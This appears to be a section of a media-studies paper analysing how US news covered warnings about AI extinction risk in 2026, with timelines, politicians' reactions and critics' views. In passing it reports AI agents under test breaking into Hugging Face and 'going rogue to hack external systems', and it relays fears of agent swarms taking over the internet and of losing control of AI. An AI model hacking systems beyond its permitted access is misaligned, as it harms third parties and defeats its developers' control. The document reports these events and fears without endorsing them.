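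Participants who read about catastrophe rated AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the second experiment, they rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests some will look significant by luck. After a correction for this, the p-value of the drop was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. In the third experiment, with 4,800 Americans, the rating rose by 0.11, which could easily be due to chance. People in every group thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophic ones.

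Reading about extinction did not reliably make people care less about bias or lost jobs, at least in the minutes afterward. Months of headlines might still have that effect, but a single session can't test that.

The critics' complaint is also about newsrooms, but the experiment can't test that part because Hoes and Gilardi supplied the headlines themselves. To find out whether extinction stories crowded out stories about other dangers, such as biased software, a researcher would have to count the stories newspapers printed about each danger before and after the warnings.

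## Insider warnings and the news, July to December 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In September, American news programmes led with the risk of human extinction after a resignation at Anthropic, and within a week President Trump was calling the danger a hoax. Content analyses of these months will take time to appear, so this section relies on dated stories, social media posts and broadcast transcripts for the order of events. These sources can show who spoke first, but not how often newspapers printed each view or whom they quoted most.

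### From a resignation to the evening news

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes him as saying that "Neither company is acting responsibly". Coxon also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Stanciuc, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake, and he argued that private companies should not decide on their own whether to build such systems.

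Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. A colleague, Samuel Marks, added that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

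The identification number of a post on X encodes the moment of posting, so it is possible to time the first responses to the minute. In Washington time, and with the publication times of two early articles added, the order was:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 September, 8.04 p.m. | Coxon announces his resignation |
| 9.27 p.m. | Hubinger agrees with him |
| 9 September, 2.18 a.m. | Marks agrees |
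| 3.33 a.m. | The Next Web, a technology site, reports the warning |
| 6.04 a.m. | Axios, a news site widely read in Washington, reports it |
| 7.00 a.m. | Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican representative, asks for a special session of Congress on AI |
| 12.46 p.m. | Nathaniel Moran, also a Republican representative, asks for cautious policymaking |
| 10 September, 11.59 a.m. | Senator Bernie Sanders announces a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence |

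Two news sites therefore reported the warning seriously before Luna responded, and hers is the earliest response from an official in that week's reports. Neither site is quite the kind of leading organisation Bennett had in mind, but Hopkins (2026) reports in a personal newsletter, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, that The Wall Street Journal ran the story within hours. The order doesn't show that the press prompted Luna, because she could have read Coxon's post herself. The post had passed 150 million views by 10 September, according to a Bloomberg figure cited by Constantin (2026) in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*.

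CBS News put Hubinger's estimate in its headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. *Jacob Ward Stuns CNN Anchors with Blunt AI Warning* (Leeman, 2026) describes how the journalist made two CNN anchors nervous on 9 September with his account of AI's dangers. The same day, Scribner (2026) explained the worst fears to Axios readers in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Seventeen hours after the resignation, *This Is an Emergency* (2026), on the progressive site Common Dreams, attacked Congress for doing nothing.

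By 11 September dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, wrote that "Washington needs to wake up and take this seriously". On a television talk show, Ted Cruz, the Republican senator who had defended the ban on state AI laws in 2025, pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks". Both remarks appear in *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026), a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg. But the senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

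The administration rejected the warning. By the evening of 10 September a senior Pentagon official had dismissed it as a "doom loop". When reporters asked Trump that day about concerns over human extinction, he replied, "No, I don't have any", and said he worried about losing to China. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports his answer alongside a call from the European Commission for global rules. On 13 September Trump accepted that AI needed some regulation but gave no details, and he blamed the warnings on unidentified "negative forces" (PBS News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026).

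Company leaders went further that weekend than in 2023, when they signed a one-sentence statement about extinction that proposed no policy. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower development. He feared that in six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one in July could take over the entire internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI supported him, writing that no competitive pressure within America should justify recklessness and that the companies would need the government's help with international coordination. Both statements appear in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

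### After Trump's posts

On Monday 14 September Trump wrote on social media that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "a HOAX". He described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The same day he telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, during an on-stage interview in Los Angeles and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over". Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, notes that Trump had placed fears about AI on the same list as the Russia investigation, climate change and his own impeachments.

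Television changed which part of the story it presented first during that day. In the morning, Savannah Guthrie opened NBC's *Today* with "Doomsday warning!" and the news that leading AI developers wanted a slowdown. In the evening, David Muir opened ABC's newscast with "President Trump rejecting the new and dire warnings about AI", and only then said that three rival companies agreed it was time to slow down. Guthrie's words come from *Networks embrace their latest form of panic* (WFMD, 2026), a radio station's copy of a Fox News column by Tim Graham. *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* (Bonilla, 2026) also quotes Muir and reports that NBC's evening news led with AI too.

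Bonilla writes for NewsBusters, a site run by the Media Research Center, a conservative press-monitoring group where Graham also works. Their quotations show what viewers heard, but their verdicts (that the networks were spreading panic, and that CBS was fairer) are opinion. Graham dates Muir's newscast to 15 September, but Muir greeted viewers on "a very busy Monday night", so it was the 14th. Muir mistakenly attributed the estimate of more than 10 per cent to a "former AI researcher", which weakened the warning. The estimate came from Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic.

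Bennett's theory would predict the shift from developers in the morning to the president in the evening, because Trump had more power over the outcome than anyone else in the story. But his posts added a position to the coverage without removing any. Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng had voiced doubts about extinction for years, but a president now backed the claim that the fear was a political conspiracy, and newscasts reported it alongside the warnings. According to Houck's *We Are DOOMED* (2026), another NewsBusters article, ABC and CBS were still criticising the White House over the lack of regulation on 30 September, after a summit there.

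Fox News may have followed Trump more closely. *Fear of an AI Apocalypse Escalates with Dire Warnings from Tech World* (Brothers, 2026) introduces a Fox media podcast of 11 September whose title referred to politicians and pundits echoing the "dire warnings". A week later, Graham called the coverage panic in a column on the Fox site. Decoding Fox News, a newsletter hostile to the channel, summarised 20 hours of the channel's programmes from the week ending 20 September in *Fox News* (2026) and found hosts defending the AI industry. This would be a reversal, because until 2024 right-leaning outlets had raised extinction somewhat more often than left-leaning ones.

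The evidence for a reversal is thin because it comes from a podcast, an opinion column and a set of talk shows, which are hard to compare. Fox also interviewed Coxon, who said Trump could be a great person to make a deal with China. Researchers could settle this by counting whom Fox quoted on extinction before and after 14 September.

Trump continued to supply occasions for coverage. On 22 September he told the United Nations that he was renaming artificial intelligence "super intelligence" because it was more accurate, and he dismissed concerns about its effects on humanity, according to PBS News' *Trump dismisses concerns about AI risks at UN* (2026). A week later he and the heads of several AI companies took questions after a lunch. Roll Call's *Donald Trump Speaks with Reporters After AI Luncheon* (2026) includes a count of the words each person spoke:

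| Speaker | Words | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | 3,538 | 57% |
| Seven company figures together | 1,205 | 19% |
| Reporters | 1,130 | 18% |
| Mike Johnson, Speaker of the House | 342 | 6% |

Amodei, who had asked for slower development 17 days earlier, spoke 110 of those words in 36 seconds out of 32 minutes. The count shows how much more material an official event gives reporters from the president than from a dissenting executive. It does not measure coverage, because reporters choose what to print.

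### The resignation as the cause

The dates suggest that insiders started this wave of coverage. Coxon posted, senior colleagues confirmed what he had written, and journalists reported it before officials had said much. The journalists' own explanation also points to insiders. In *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) told readers that the warnings were vague and "impossible to validate or appraise". They published the warnings because they had spoken to dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them increasingly frightened. These people also saw models that the public could not, so it seemed "reckless not to take them seriously".

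VandeHei and Allen, two of Axios's founders, added that members of Congress and federal agencies especially needed to know what AI's creators feared. In Bennett's account, journalists learn from officials which views are credible, but VandeHei and Allen learned this from people in the industry and passed it on to officials.

Their reasoning resembles source indexing (following people who know the subject), whose weakness is that a reporter who cannot check a claim relies entirely on the speaker's standing. Coxon's standing was modest. He had been at Anthropic for about four months and became famous through the coverage. Hubinger and Paul Christiano, a researcher who had been head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are better examples of insiders who had standing before the coverage. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human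 extinction warning*, reports that Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

Edward Snowden's documents had kept the surveillance story in the news, but Coxon had no documents. Hubinger's reply may have had the same effect, because Anthropic could hardly dismiss the head of its own alignment research as ignorant. Hopkins noted the next day that nobody at the company had denied the claim. Others left later. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit and called the company's culture "broken", Digital Market Reports wrote that month. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls.

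The case that insiders widened the range of coverage is weaker. Leading newspapers had treated extinction as a credible risk since the spring of 2023, and the Financial Times had reported the demand for a pause that season. Hubinger added a number and the authority of someone still in the job. Amodei and Altman became the most powerful supporters of slower development so far. They were all new backers of positions that newspapers had already covered, so coverage in September grew mostly in amount and prominence.

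### The July break-in as the cause

AI staff had also issued warnings before. The right-to-warn letter of June 2024 mentioned extinction and drew worldwide coverage, but Congress did not react nearly as quickly as it did in September 2026. The break-in is an obvious possible explanation, because it was a real example of an abstract fear, while Coxon had warned of something that had not yet happened.

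People on every side of the argument referred to hacking by AI agents. Amodei cited it as a reason to slow down. Reuters reported that the warnings followed cases of AI agents "going rogue to hack external systems". On *Today*, Josh Tyrangiel of The Atlantic told Guthrie that people should be extremely worried, and then described the attack on Hugging Face. Even Karl Bode, a technology journalist who thought the September coverage was absurd, wrote that recent hacks by AI agents had driven Coxon to speak. When Trump and the executives faced reporters on 29 September, one of the first questions was who should be accountable when an AI agent commits a crime like hacking.

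But the break-in alone did not start the wave. Weeks passed between July and 8 September, and Solender dates the frenzy in Congress from Coxon's post. The break-in probably made the warning believable, and people then used the warning to interpret the break-in. Event-driven news would be expected to work this way if insiders, not officials, were the first to interpret the event.

Other things had changed since 2024. Midterm elections were two months away, and the companies' chief executives were asking for restraint. Stories from July and August would help to separate these causes. If leading newspapers were already quoting credible people who saw the break-in as a step towards losing control of AI, then the break-in had prompted that interpretation before Coxon resigned. If they treated it as an ordinary security failure by one company, the insiders introduced that interpretation.

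California sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Coxon's warning had reached the evening newscasts nine weeks earlier, so unlike most dissenters of the Iraq years, he did not need a lawsuit to get coverage.

### Danger as advertising

Several critics argued that the coverage served the companies. On 14 September, the day of the evening newscasts, Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that a choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. The science writer Philip Ball (2026) attacked the coverage's sources in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, arguing that most of the AI industry's predictions have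 been wrong and that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it.

Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, argues that talk of doom helps companies by exaggerating what their software can do, preparing the public for laws that protect established firms, distancing executives from their own bad choices, and drawing attention away from less fantastical problems. He thinks media owners gain too, because doom brings in readers without challenging anyone powerful. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the British campaign group Pull The Plug, uses "criti-hype" to mean exaggerated self-criticism that advertises a technology's power. Jones also complains that journalists repeated percentages and seldom asked for evidence.

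People on the right voiced a similar suspicion. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the elections and to the threat that open-source AI poses to the big companies. Bonilla accused the networks of helping the industry get rules written in its favour. By mid-September, the charge that warnings of doom were a commercial or political campaign had support from within the administration as well as from left-wing magazines.

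The critics have a point about evidence. Neither Coxon nor Hubinger published a calculation, and VandeHei and Allen admitted that they could not check the claims. Linehan (2026) concluded in the Irish Times article *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that media coverage left people "uncomfortably short on answers". A reporter who printed Hubinger's 10 per cent could at least have asked how he reached it and what would lower it. But Bode overstates his case when he writes that the press had told people software was becoming conscious. The posts that started the story were about systems that improve themselves beyond human control, which does not require consciousness.

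Coxon's account of his finances weighs against the charge of self-promotion. He told Axios that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he no longer gained anything if the company's value rose. Bode counters that Coxon had already made a small fortune. Both can be true, but someone trying to promote the shares would be unlikely to give them up. The warnings were also bad publicity. Coxon accused both of his employers of gambling with people's lives, and Hubinger wrote that his employer was not clearly on track to solve its central safety problem.

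The timing also makes it less likely that a company campaign started the wave. Days before the resignation, Altman and other OpenAI leaders had said that AI was entering a frightening and uncontrollable phase. If executives' warnings had been enough, Congress would have reacted then, but it reacted when a departing employee accused the companies. The theory that the warnings were advertising fits the following weekend better, when Amodei and Altman joined in and asked for government help that might benefit large firms.

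Share prices don't settle whether the warnings had a commercial motive. Stocks slipped on Monday morning because slower development could reduce demand for chips and data-centre materials, but those losses fell on suppliers, not on the AI laboratories. Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public, and its staff's fear of its product might put off some investors but convince others that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Huang's motives are open to the same doubt, since he described the risks as overblown and his company sells the chips.

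Sincere warnings could still produce coverage that suits the industry. If Amodei thinks AI might kill everyone and Huang thinks he is exaggerating, a reporter can quote both and never mention water use, wages or weapons. Lennard's and Ball's objections appeared in The Intercept, Prospect and The New World, which are not among the organisations that Bennett's theory is about. There is not yet a count of how often leading newspapers quoted such critics in news stories. Data centres did not depend on critics for attention, because Johnson had scheduled a House vote on a bill to regulate them.

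### An older split among officials

Officials had disagreed about AI long before Coxon resigned. By 2025 members of Congress were divided over the risk of human extinction from AI, and fights over state laws and the Pentagon's contract with Anthropic had made AI a regular subject of political conflict. Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI oversight when he returned to office, but did not issue a fuller order of his own until June 2026. Three days after the resignation, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran were promoting a bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, and they had probably begun negotiating it before Coxon resigned.

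Given this history, September's coverage doesn't contradict the strict version of the claim about AI coverage, but only because officials had begun disagreeing in public long before. Once officials are permanently divided, every new story comes after the split, so the timing of stories can no longer count against the theory.

Officials did not set off this particular wave of coverage. Solender found that congressional leaders still showed little urgency on 11 September, when the House had four working days left before the election. The sharp conflict over extinction, with Sanders seeking a ban and Trump calling the danger a hoax, formed after the insiders spoke. Reporters helped create it. Trump was answering their questions when he first said that month that he had no concerns, much as the White House was when it first commented on extinction in 2023.

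Once the conflict existed, party leaders influenced coverage in a way researchers did not. Trump compared AI fears to climate change, and the comparison holds in one respect, because journalists report a president's disbelief in either case, whatever specialists think.

In October 2026 the public was less divided than its leaders. An AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that 64 per cent of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and that only 8 per cent thought development too slow. Under Bennett's guideline, newspapers should look beyond officials when official debate excludes a stable majority. Many Democrats in Congress, and a few Republicans, were voicing the majority's concern, so newspapers would have printed much the same thing whether they followed officials or the public.
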